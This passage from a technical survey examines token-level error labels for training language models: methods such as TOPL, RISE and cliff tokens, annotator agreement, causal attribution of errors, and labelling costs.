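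A language model normally ends in a decoding head, which turns the internal state at each position into probabilities for the next token. During training, TOPL replaces it with a classification head that takes the state at token k and outputs p, the probability that this token is faithful to the document. The loss is −log p for a good token and −log(1 − p) for an inserted error, as in TLCR's classifier but without neutral tokens. The 38 in the egg answer is an inserted error, so its loss is 2.3 if the head outputs a p of 0.9 and 0.1 if it outputs a p of 0.1.

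Training freezes the model's own weights and adjusts only a LoRA adapter, made of two small matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W. The adapted layer uses W + cBA, where c is a fixed scale. Afterwards, Huang and colleagues discard the classification head, merge the adapter into W and restore the original decoding head. The model can then write summaries again, although this training did not include next-token prediction.

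It isn't obvious why this should improve its writing. The proposed explanation is that A and B have separate jobs. For an internal state h, the adapter adds

c Σᵢ vᵢ (aᵢ · h),

where aᵢ is a row of A and vᵢ is a column of B. The product aᵢ · h measures how well the state matches a pattern, such as "this token is unfaithful", and vᵢ is the direction in which the adapter then pushes the state. In line with this, A separates good from bad tokens better after TOPL than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.75 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). But TOPL trains the adapter to make exactly this distinction, so the result is weak evidence about writing. Pushing the state along B's directions did change how factual the summaries were, though it also did so for some models trained with other methods.

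### Results on eleven summarisation datasets

Huang and colleagues trained three models on the FAVA data and tested them on 11 other summarisation datasets, using up to 300 documents from each. A checking model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, scored how well the document supported each sentence of a summary. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
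| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Same classifier, one label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Token-level DPO | 80.6 | 85.4 | 78.9 |
| Unlikelihood training (bad tokens become less likely) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| TLDR (token classifier, adapters in all layers) | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |

TOPL had the best score with Qwen and Gemma, but unlikelihood training narrowly beat it with Llama. TOPL's 0.7-point lead over TLDR with Gemma was smaller than the variation between training runs. On held-out FAVA texts, TOPL did worse than DPO with Gemma, at 81.2 against 84.8.

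The sequence-level version, which uses one label per summary, learns from the same texts, so comparing it with TOPL nearly isolates the value of token labels. TOPL beats it by 2.4 to 4.8 points. However, TOPL has no adapters in the final layers, where they brought little benefit or did harm, while the sequence-level version has them in every layer of Qwen and Gemma. TLDR is the fairer comparison for those two models because it also adapts every layer. It beats the sequence-level version by 1.0 point with Qwen and 1.7 with Gemma. With Llama, TOPL and the sequence-level version adapt the same layers, and TOPL leads by 4.8 points. Token labels therefore seem to help, but by an amount that varies a lot between models.

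The score measures only whether the document supports what a summary says, so a summary that leaves out the main point can still score 100. Huang and colleagues did not measure coverage, but they did check that TOPL's summaries weren't simply shorter. With Gemma, TOPL's summaries were slightly longer than those from supervised fine-tuning.

They also trained Qwen3-8B for translation, using four language pairs from MLQE-PE. The tags in MLQE-PE come from translators' corrections, so they mark real machine translation errors rather than inserted ones. On a separate set of translations, TOPL scored 93.0 on the quality measure XCOMET, compared with 92.3 for TLDR, 91.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 89.7 for unlikelihood training.

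### Random labels and the Qwen problem

To find out which properties of the labels matter, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on altered versions of the FAVA data.

| Version | Tokens with labels (millions) | Good tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.91 | 67.2 |
| Random labels | 2.91 | 49.8 |
| Balanced | 1.40 | 49.5 |
| Mostly bad | 1.43 | 32.9 |
| Mostly good | 1.38 | 65.8 |
| Balanced, more tokens | 1.82 | 50.0 |
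| Good only | 1.95 | 100 |

The balanced, mostly good and mostly bad versions gave similar results. Training on good tokens alone did clearly worse than training on the larger balanced version, despite using slightly more tokens. This makes sense because a classifier trained only on good tokens can reach a loss near zero by labeling every token good, whatever the document contains.

Random labels should be just as useless, since the best a classifier can do with them is output about 0.5 for every token. They substantially lowered the scores with Llama and Gemma, but Qwen3-8B still did better than before training. Huang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that Qwen models can benefit from meaningless training signals.

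Testing only Qwen3-8B, and only against its starting point, would have made random labels look like a working method. An improvement over the starting model is therefore poor evidence that labels are useful, particularly for Qwen models. A better test compares real labels with random ones in at least two model families. The 2020 translation study used random markings for the same comparison, though with only one model.

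Huang and colleagues' other results are open to the same doubt. They tested the balance of good and bad tokens only on Qwen3-8B, the model that improved even with random labels, so the balance may matter more for Llama or Gemma. The translation experiment also used only Qwen3-8B and had no random-label control. TOPL beat other methods trained on the same model there, which is better evidence than beating the model before this training, but it's still unclear how much of the lead comes from the translators' tags.

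### Wrong details in image captions

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the token classifier in the TLDR rows for models that describe images. Llama 3.1 70B was given a correct caption without the image and made a minimal change to it, such as turning one duck into four or a yellow object into a blue one. The changes covered eight types of error, including wrong positions, colours and counts. A second prompt checked that each change was of the intended type and more than a paraphrase, and a program then labelled the tokens by comparing the original and changed captions.

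The classifier built on PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters, judged 98.6% of tokens correctly, but calling every token good would have scored above 95%. Its average precision on the bad tokens was only 41.3, though random scores would get less than 5. GPT-4o scored 19.7 when prompted to do the same task.

Fu and colleagues restored the original decoding head after training, as TOPL later did, but they varied how much of the adapter to merge. The table shows accuracy on two tests of image understanding.

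| Share of the adapter merged | PaliGemma, counting | PaliGemma, positions | Llama 3.2 11B, counting | Llama 3.2 11B, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 78.3 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| A quarter | 71.7 | 80.4 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Half | 71.7 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| All | 12.5 | 2.1 | 61.7 | 65.7 |

With the full adapter, PaliGemma could hardly answer. The classification loss does nothing to preserve a model's ability to write, so a large enough change can destroy that ability. TOPL also merges its whole adapter, but that adapter is far smaller (rank 4, compared with 512) and does not change the final layers.

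The classifier can also direct human annotators to likely errors. Three annotators needed an average of 33 seconds to correct a machine-written caption when the classifier highlighted suspicious tokens, and 111 seconds when they knew only whether the caption as a whole was good or bad. The annotators cross-checked the corrected captions, but Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of those corrected with and without highlights. Annotators who rely on highlights could overlook errors that the classifier missed.

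### Subtle errors in mathematical solutions

Inserted errors can also supply preference pairs without any token labels. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, in which the policy model inserts errors into its own correct solutions. It edits one step at a time by changing a number, substituting the wrong value, dropping a term, swapping two terms or changing a symbol. About ten tokens change per step, and a program discards pairs whose edit distance is too large. No program checks that the edited step is wrong, and some edits, such as swapping the two terms of a sum, leave it correct.

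Each correct step and its damaged copy form a pair for DPO. Training also uses ordinary pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution that the model wrote itself. Because DPO can make both versions of a near-identical pair less likely, RISE adds the term −λ log p(correct version) whenever the correct version has become less likely than it was before training.

| Version | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
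|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Without inserted errors | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Inserted errors only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Without the extra term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

Adding inserted errors to the ordinary pairs improves accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Inserted errors alone work about as well as the ordinary pairs, which contain the model's natural errors. This doesn't show that the two kinds of error are equally good, because the ordinary pairs compare whole solutions with many differences, while the inserted errors are confined to a few tokens.

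The exact types of error hardly matter. Qwen2-7B scored 88.3 on GSM8K and 59.7 on MATH when the prompt didn't specify a type of error, almost the same as with the five designed types. It did best with only one damaged step per problem.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Min and colleagues object that inserted errors follow a limited set of patterns and may not reflect how models really fail. They therefore trained TokenHD on solutions that a model had written without being asked to make mistakes.

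In the FAVA data, for example, wrong relations make up 20% of the inserted errors but less than 5% of the errors that annotators found in real responses. The paper's two breakdowns of the real errors give different figures for most types, but wrong relations are rare in both.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that a better match between inserted and natural errors may not be enough. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The program that inserted them imitated mistakes the researchers had seen models make. For multiplication, they collected 100 natural errors from each model and sampled 10,000 inserted errors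 at the same point in each solution. The samples included the exact natural error in 95–99% of cases.

Wu and colleagues tested the models by cutting off a solution just after its first error and having the model continue. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognised 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones. It corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones.

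The likely reason is that natural errors occur where the model's own calculation goes wrong, whereas an inserted error can fall on a step that the model would have got right, so it stands out. A natural error is the model's own most likely answer, and when the models detected one but failed to correct it, they usually repeated the same wrong step.

This is a serious problem for classifiers that have to judge arithmetic or reasoning without a source to compare it with. Summaries are easier to judge because the original document provides an independent check. FAVA, which looks up Wikipedia passages before it judges a text, was trained only on inserted errors but still handled real responses fairly well. Its F1 for finding sentences with errors was about 80, compared with 61 to 74 for GPT-4 without the passages. However, people who checked the individual errors it flagged agreed with only 56%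 of them.

Natural errors also have limits as training data, because they differ between models. TokenHD was trained on GPT-4o-mini's mistakes and was much worse at finding Gemini's. The most direct test for TOPL would be to compare training on summaries with inserted errors to training on summaries with the policy model's own errors, marked by annotators. Huang and colleagues have not run this comparison, though they suggest that cleaner inserted errors could improve the results.

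## Whether the marked tokens are the ones at fault

An inserted error has a known position, but annotators have to find a model's natural errors, which raises three separate questions about the labels. Do different annotators mark the same place? Is the marked token wrong? Did that token cause the model's wrong answer? Papers often answer only one of these and treat the result as a measure of label quality. For example, *TLCR*'s 81.4% measures agreement with GPT-4's edits, while the human ratings of TokenHD's reference labels assess whether the marked text is wrong.

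In the egg answer, "3 boxes hold 38 eggs. Selling 10 leaves 28", any editor would change 28 to 26, so annotators agree on which token to mark, and that token is wrong. But suppose the policy model continued the response many times from several points, with these invented results.

| Response so far | Continuations that reach 26 (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 boxes hold | 80 |
| 3 boxes hold 38 | 5 |
| 3 boxes hold 38 eggs. Selling 10 leaves | 5 |
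| 3 boxes hold 38 eggs. Selling 10 leaves 28 | 0 |

In the 5%, the model notices its mistake and corrects it. Writing 38 lowered the chance of a correct answer by 75 percentage points, and writing 28 lowered it by only the remaining 5, so a label on 28 marks a wrong token that did little to cause the failure.

### Agreement on the place

Agreement studies mostly use three measures. Cohen's κ, like Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't work for spans that annotators draw freely, because it needs fixed units, such as lines. Span F1 is based on how much of each annotator's spans the other also marked. γ pairs up the two sets of spans and scores how well the pairs match in position and category, correcting for chance and giving some credit for near misses.

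Span F1 heavily penalizes differences in span width. If one annotator marks "38" and another marks "3 boxes hold 38 eggs.", the overlap covers all of the first span but only 2 of the 21 characters in the second. The F1 is 0.17, although both annotators may have objected to the same number.

Kasner and colleagues compared language models with people on three tasks, including marking errors in short reports about weather, football and phones. On that task, DeepSeek-R1's marks had an F1 of only 0.23 and a γ of 0.19 when compared with crowdworkers' marks. The best models mostly agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but that agreement was fairly low. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators also had negligible agreement on spans.

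Models' marks can be correct even when they agree poorly with human marks. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% fully correct. Yet the correct marks had only a 24% overlap with human marks, or 51% if the categories could differ. The models had often found real faults that people hadn't marked. They also made strange mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage with the explanation that it "aligns with the data".

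Of 108 human marks, 45% were fully correct, 4% were partly correct, and 16% were on a real fault but had the wrong category. A label that only marks a token as bad needs no category, so up to 65% of the human marks would be usable for training. These percentages are rough because the samples contained equal numbers from each category, however rare, and only one person checked each mark.

Agreement is much higher when annotators look for something narrower. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, two native speakers of each of five languages marked phrases in which a model contradicts or affirms a user's false statement. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the same 200 lines per language.

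| Language | Two people: κ, F1, γ | Gemini and people: κ, F1, γ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82, 0.77, 0.69 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.69 |
| German | 0.80, 0.78, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.88, 0.82, 0.78 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.87, 0.85, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.76, 0.67 |
| Yoruba | 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.67, 0.71, 0.66 |

In English, Gemini agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other on both span measures. The gap in the other languages may be partly artificial, because both speakers started from the same suggested labels, which the lead annotator had made from an English translation. The task is also easier than finding errors, since annotators judge only the wording and not the facts.

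### Naming one token or one step

Annotators can also look for only the first error. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave failed answers by small Qwen3 models to four stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked each to identify the first wrong token. People then checked the cases where at least two agreed.

| Task | Two or more agree exactly (%) | Two or more agree within three tokens (%) | People approve the latter (%) |
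|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 57.4 | 86.7 | 97.3 |
| Following instructions | 74.3 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Mathematics | 56.0 | 88.0 | 86.4 |

Agreement by chance would be between 1% and 8%. Still, two out of four is a lenient standard, because four models make six pairs and only one pair has to match. The people judged a suggested token instead of finding their own, which probably raised their approval. For mathematics, multiplying the last two figures gives 76%, the share of failures where two models agree on a location and a person accepts it.

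A tolerance of three tokens matters little in a long solution, but in the egg answer it would stretch from the opening "3" to "Selling". The results for code also look better than they are, because Tan and colleagues had to exclude 43% of the code failures from their main analysis when they couldn't identify a first wrong token.

Numbered steps make it easier to say where an error is. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models solved problems either in numbered steps or in ordinary running text. Three stronger models then looked for the first error, giving a step number for the numbered solutions and a quote for the others. All three chose the same step 51% of the time, and they were within one step of each other 74% of the time and within two steps 85% of the time. With quotes, they agreed 58% of the time, even with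 a tolerance of a tenth of the solution's length.

The comparison is reasonably fair, because wrong solutions had 12.6 steps on average, which makes one step about 8% of the length, close to the tolerance for quotes. If anything, the 58% overstates how well the quotes did, since it leaves out cases in which a program couldn't find one of the quotes in the solution. But steps in these experiments averaged between 34 and 186 tokens, depending on the model, so agreement on a step is much less precise than agreement on a token.

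Some disagreement comes from differences in instructions. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) prompts GPT-4o to ignore tokens whose errors result from earlier ones. Under that rule, GPT-4o and an editor would label 28 differently, even though they would agree on the arithmetic.

### Edits that no error required

Grammar correction datasets are good for measuring over-editing because their human corrections change little. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested language models on CWEB-G, a set of website texts with few errors. Only 19.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's edits matched the human corrections. If all the model's edits became token labels, about four fifths would penalise text that the human editor had left alone or corrected differently.

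Their remedy samples eight corrections of the same sentence from one model. A program lists the edits in each correction and counts how many of the eight contain each edit e. It then applies only the edits for which

count(e) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold between 1 and 8. Suppose all eight corrections of the egg answer change 38 to 36, and three also change "Selling 10" to "After selling 10". With τ at 5, only the change to 36 survives.

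One of the paper's examples contains the phrase "when the semester start". Llama corrected "start" to "starts", but it also replaced "can not" with "can't" and the British "travelling" with "traveling", then added unrelated text at the end. With τ at 7, only the correction to "starts" remained.

The table shows the results on CWEB-G. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match the human ones, and recall is the share of human edits that the model found.

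| Model | Precision, one correction | Precision, vote | Recall, one correction | Recall, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 40.8 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 42.0 | 53.5 | 46.8 |

Voting improved precision for every model but also removed many correct edits, including nearly half of Llama's. Voting works badly on texts that need a lot of correction. On German learners' essays, Gemma 3 12B's recall fell from 53.9 to 39.6 while its precision hardly changed, so its F0.5 dropped from 56.5 to 52.8.

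The best threshold on CWEB-G was 8 for all three models, so the table's voting results there include only edits that appeared in all eight samples. Even so, about 60% of these edits didn't match the human corrections. Some may be valid corrections that the human editor didn't choose. Others presumably reflect the model's own tendencies, which voting can't filter out when they appear in every sample.

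### Several valid corrections

Two editors can both make the fewest possible changes and still produce different labels. "The egg come from a farm" becomes correct if "egg" changes to "eggs" or if "come" changes to "comes". The first correction labels only "egg" as negative, and the second labels only "come". Both change one token, so edit distance can't determine which labels are right.

Editors differ a great deal in which words they change. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which six professionals corrected the same translations into Italian, and six did the same for Dutch. They compared the words each editor changed with those changed by the other five. The average F1 was 0.41, ranging from 0.34 to 0.47. Random scores would get 0.27, and the best trained error detector got 0.37. A detector that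 scores 0.37 against one editor's labels may therefore be nearly as good at predicting them as another professional.

The labels don't record why an editor changed a word, either. *IndicQE-APE* reproduced existing OK and BAD tags using only the translations and their corrections, and the result had a correlation of 0.963 with the published tags over 633,988 tokens. Such tags add no information to the two texts, so a change from "travelling" to "traveling" gets the same tag as the correction of a wrong dose or date.

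### What averaging can repair

The natural response is to collect several corrections and average them. Sarti and colleagues gave each token a score equal to the number of editors who had changed it. If six editors all correct "38" and one of them also rewrites "leaves", "38" gets a score of 6 and "leaves" gets 1. These scores separate errors from personal taste without editors having to explain their changes.

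As Sarti and colleagues added editors, the scores of the automatic error detectors correlated more closely with the counts. Averaging makes almost any noisy measurement easier to predict, so this alone doesn't prove that the counts identify errors better. It does suggest that some of the disagreement between editors follows a pattern. The detectors included simple measures of the translation model's own uncertainty, which seem to pick out words that editors are likely to disagree about.

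Averaging works less well when editors correct the same error in different ways. If three of six editors change "egg" and the other three change "come", both tokens get a score of 3. The sentence is certainly wrong, but every minimal correction keeps one of the two tokens, and training on the averages would penalise both. It would also treat them the same as a word that three editors dislike for its style, which gets a 3 too but may not be wrong.

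Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the editors share, as the unanimous edits on CWEB-G show. Adding different models helps only if their votes have enough weight to change the result. In TokenHD's weighted vote, the other three critics together can't make up for an error that o4-mini always misses.

All the editors will change 28 to 26, however many take part. Averaging their edits therefore gives 28 the highest possible score, the same as 38, although the answer was already almost certain to be wrong.

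### The token that lost the right answer

To find out which token caused a failure, researchers let the model continue its solution from each token and count how often it still reaches the right answer. Lin, Liang and colleagues (*Critical Tokens Matter*, 2024) did this for 200 wrong solutions by Llama 3 8B, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, with 64 continuations per token. They call a token critical if none of its 64 continuations succeeds and fewer than 5% succeed after any later token. They study the first such token in a solution.

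The critical token differed from the error token that people had marked in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. On MATH, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. In one example, the model wrote that someone "owed" an amount, and no continuation from there reached the right answer, whereas "paid" often led to it.

The critical tokens affect the result. When Lin and colleagues forced the model to choose a different token at the critical position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded. With 64 attempts, the model solved more than 90% of the problems at least once.

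The 65% and 87% probably overstate the mismatch, because only an exact match counts. Tan and colleagues' models agreed exactly on 56% of the mathematical errors but came within three tokens on 88%, so many of Lin's mismatches could be off by only a few tokens. The definition of a critical token also favours late tokens. In the invented egg example, 5% of continuations still succeed after 38 and none after 28, so the critical token is 28, even though nearly all of the drop in the success rate came at 38.

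Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for a sharp drop instead. Let p be the success rate before a token and p′ the rate after it, each estimated from 64 continuations. The token is a cliff if

p − p′ > 0.1 + 1.645 √((p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)) / 64).

The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the second term allows for chance variation. For 38, the drop is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.19, so 38 is a cliff. For 28, the drop is 0.05, which can never be enough to make it a cliff.

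Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in 1,610 solutions by seven models. To test the cliffs' effect, they sampled new continuations of wrong solutions from just before and just after the first cliff. With Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it.

Some individual cliffs are probably noise. Even if the true success rate stays at 50% from one token to the next, two estimates from 64 continuations will differ by enough to pass the test roughly once in 300 tokens. The new continuations confirm only that cliffs matter on average. The number of cliffs also depends on the 0.1 in the formula, and raising it to 0.2 leaves only 202.

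A cliff isn't always an error and doesn't always lead to failure. In a solution by Qwen3-4B to a competition problem, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. Neither token was the visible mistake, which was a miscalculated 443. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected its arithmetic and got the right answer. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% ended correctly. A label that penalises every cliff would therefore penalise tokens in many successful solutions.

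This kind of test is far too slow for routine labelling. It took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs, or about two and a half hours per solution, and it works only on problems whose answers a program can check.

Marked errors are still some evidence about causes, at least for whole steps. Samanta and colleagues had models restart their wrong solutions at various points. Restarts from before the first error the stronger models had identified were two to four times as likely to succeed as restarts that kept that error.

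However, replacing the marked token is often not enough to correct the answer. Tan and colleagues looked for a replacement for the first wrong token that would put the answer back on a correct path. They considered the model's ten most likely tokens, then a larger model's, and finally their own suggestions. They found no such replacement in 37% of code failures, 38% of math failures, and 67–68% of instruction-following and tool-use failures. The marked tokens may still have been at fault in these cases, since a small model may fail again later.

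For agents that work in many steps, *CausalFlow* (2026) combines the minimal edit with a test of its effect. A language model proposes several minimally edited versions of a step, and the agent runs again from each one. The step counts as responsible if at least one of these runs succeeds, so a harmless step can be blamed because of one lucky run. Several steps can also count as responsible for the same failure. In the egg answer, changing the second sentence to "Selling 10 leaves 26" gives the right result even though the 38 remains, so the step containing 28 would count as responsible too.

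## What the labels cost and what they add to training

Having a person or a model mark the faults is far cheaper than Ko and colleagues' method of testing the effect of every token. The price of using a model depends mostly on how much it writes, including reasoning hidden from the customer.

### The price of one labelled response

Suppose a 500-token response has three faults of ten tokens each. One of the strongest public models costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the prompt contains the response, a 100-token question and 400 tokens of instructions, the input costs 0.8 cents.

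The number of output tokens depends on the labelling method. A full rewrite takes about 500 tokens. Semin and colleagues' formulas give about 520 for a tagged copy and 55 for three quotes. Giving only the number of the first faulty sentence takes about 10, plus about 70 input tokens to number the sentences. In practice, a judge usually explains its choice, which makes the output longer. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one such judgement of about 290 words, or roughly 400 tokens.

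Providers also charge for hidden reasoning at the output rate, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) reports for a related model. The last column assumes 2,000 reasoning tokens, which cost 8 cents.

| Route | Visible output (tokens) | Without hidden reasoning (cents) | With hidden reasoning (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | 500 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Tagged copy | 520 | 2.9 | 10.9 |
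| Quoted spans | 55 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| First mistake, number only | 10 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| First mistake, with explanation | 400 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Human highlighting | – | 104 | – |

Quoting costs almost two thirds less than rewriting if the model does no hidden reasoning, but only 17% less if it does, because finding the faults then costs more than reporting them. The figure of 2,000 reasoning tokens is a guess, and the true number could be much higher. Qwen3-8B sometimes used up its limit of 16,384 tokens in Semin and colleagues' tests, and that much reasoning would cost 66 cents at these prices.

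The format matters more for long responses. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the AIME 2025 competition average about 23,000 tokens. Reading one costs 18 cents, and writing it out again costs 92 cents. In one software engineering set-up, agents used about 131,000 tokens per task, which would cost $1.05 to read and another $5.24 to write out again.

The human cost estimate combines CH-Wang and colleagues' timing of 455 seconds per pair of answers, or about 228 seconds per answer, with the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues' crowd workers earned. If annotators rank the answers anyway, adding three highlights takes about ten more seconds and costs about 5 cents, which is less than the cost of using a model with hidden reasoning. Judging all 500 tokens by hand, at three seconds each, would cost $6.88.

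Some routes also need a reference solution. Reading an existing 500-token solution adds 0.4 cents. Having the model write one, with another 2,000 tokens of reasoning, adds about 10 cents, but all responses to the same problem can share it, so with 12 responses the cost is less than a cent per response.

The reference also has to be correct. Han and colleagues had three models judge whether 100 mathematical solutions were correct. Replacing a correct reference solution with an incorrect one lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 93% to 51%, about chance, and the strongest judge's from 92% to 81%.

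There are several ways to lower these prices. Anthropic charges half as much for input to Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million tokens. It also halves its rates for batch processing with earlier models. A batch discount suits a fixed dataset better than reinforcement learning, which needs labels for responses the policy model has just written. A small trained detector such as TokenHD produces labels without generating any text.

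### Gains from the edits and gains from the labels

A rewrite costs only 1.8 cents more than a set of quotes, and it supplies corrected text. The experiments in earlier sections give some idea of how much that text helps training compared with the labels. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

| Case | Measure | Gain from edited or corrected data | Extra gain from token labels |
|---|---|---|---|
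| Heidelberg translation study | Fewer edits per 100 words | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| RLMEC, 13B models | Average accuracy on four tests (points) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| TLCR | MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | −0.47 | 0.83 |
| Xu and colleagues | Win rate (points) | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Elo rating by people | 147 | 22 |
| TOPL, three models | Support by the source (0 to 100) | −4.2 to −0.6 | 1.0 to 4.8 |

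The rows do not measure exactly the same thing. CH-Wang and colleagues used no token labels, so their 22-point gain came from splitting one rewrite into single steps. Xu and colleagues' 4.7-point figure compares results from two different judges. TOPL's first figure compares training on one label per summary with ordinary fine-tuning.

In four of the six cases, the data contributed more than the labels. The exceptions are TLCR and TOPL, where adding the edited or damaged text with only one label per response made results worse. A likely reason is that neither method teaches the policy model to write the corrected text. TLCR uses the edits to train a separate classifier, and TOPL trains the model to classify tokens, so both methods depend on the labels to show what was changed. In the translation study, RLMEC and CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the policy model learns from the corrected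 text directly. Xu and colleagues' result doesn't fit this explanation, since their edits also reached the policy model only through a reward model.

### When a step's effect is spread over its tokens

He and Li argued in September 2026 that single tokens are too small a unit for measuring credit. Their paper, *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, concerns measurements like those behind the cliff tokens. A program samples N continuations from before a token and N from after it, and compares how often they succeed. If the true difference in the success rate is Δ, then

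N ≥ (2 / Δ²) ln(2 / α)

is enough to tell whether the token helped or hurt, with a probability of error of at most α.

Suppose a ten-token step lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and α is 0.05. Measuring the whole step takes 47 continuations on each side. If every token contributes an equal 4 points, measuring one token takes 4,612 on each side, about 100 times as many. When the tokens of an m-token step contribute equally, measuring one takes m² times as many continuations as measuring the whole step, and measuring all of them takes m³ times as many.

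He and Li state the condition that the effect must be spread over many of the step's tokens, and they note that it may instead be concentrated in a few decisive ones. With a wrong digit or name, it is usually concentrated. In the invented figures for the egg answer, the token "38" lowered the success rate from 80% to 5%. Detecting that 75-point drop takes 14 continuations on each side, whether the program measures the single token or the whole sentence, because the other tokens contribute nothing. The program still has to find the right token, which it can do by repeatedly halving the sentence. Three halvings are enough for six tokens.

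One of Han and colleagues' examples contains both kinds of fault. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 100 have a prime factor greater than 4. The policy model counted the multiples of 2, 3 and 5, subtracted them from 100 and got 26. The right answer is 80. Including the 5 is a single-token error, because 5 is itself a prime greater than 4. But the plan is also wrong, because a multiple of 2 or 3 can have a larger prime factor, as 14 does. Dropping the 5 would only change the answer to 33. The fault in the plan spans several lines and can't be traced to a single token.

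The m² penalty doesn't apply to edits, highlights or quotes, because nobody estimates them from continuations. Quoting a harmful word takes a critic the same effort whether the word's effect is large or small, but the critic's verdict doesn't measure that effect. Zhang's survey treats such verdicts as proxies for causal credit unless researchers have calibrated them against continuations or similar tests.

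Whole steps can be hard to measure too. In a study of 30,000 steps by Qwen3-1.7B, He and Li sampled 128 continuations for each measurement. The average step raised the success rate by 3.2 points in successful solutions and lowered it by 2.1 points in failed ones. By their formula, 128 continuations guarantee the right sign only for an effect of at least 24 points. Their averages over thousands of steps are much more reliable than any single measurement.

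For training, He and Li replaced these measurements with a signal that is easier to compute. After each step, a program adds "Therefore, the answer is" and the reference answer, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. A step that raises this probability counts as useful. The signal's correlation with the measured effect was only 0.25 in successful solutions and 0.21 in failed ones.

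Their training method, R²OPL, reinforces the policy model's correct solutions and applies on-policy distillation to the wrong ones. The step signal adjusts the strength of both. With Qwen3-1.7B, the method averaged 59.4% over eight benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for the best competing method. Without the step signal, the average fell only to 58.8%, but training took 500 steps instead of 250 to reach its best result. Without distillation on the wrong solutions, the average fell to 50.0%. Distillation gives every token its own signal, so He and Li's argument against measuring the effects of tokens does not apply to training on token-level signals.

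### One number per wrong solution

Cliff needs only the position of the first mistake. A teacher model solves the problem, and a program checks its answer. If the teacher's answer is wrong, training on that problem uses ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, the teacher compares the policy model's solutions with its own and gives the number of the first faulty sentence in each wrong solution.

GRPO samples several solutions to each problem. Let μ be the share that are right, and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Every token of a right solution has the advantage A₊ = (1 − μ)/σ, and every token of a wrong one has A₋ = −μ/σ. Cliff changes these to

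- A₊ − b in a right solution;
- λA₊ − b before the first faulty sentence of a wrong solution;
- A₋ − b from that sentence onwards.

The offset b brings the average over all tokens to zero. Han and colleagues set λ to 0.

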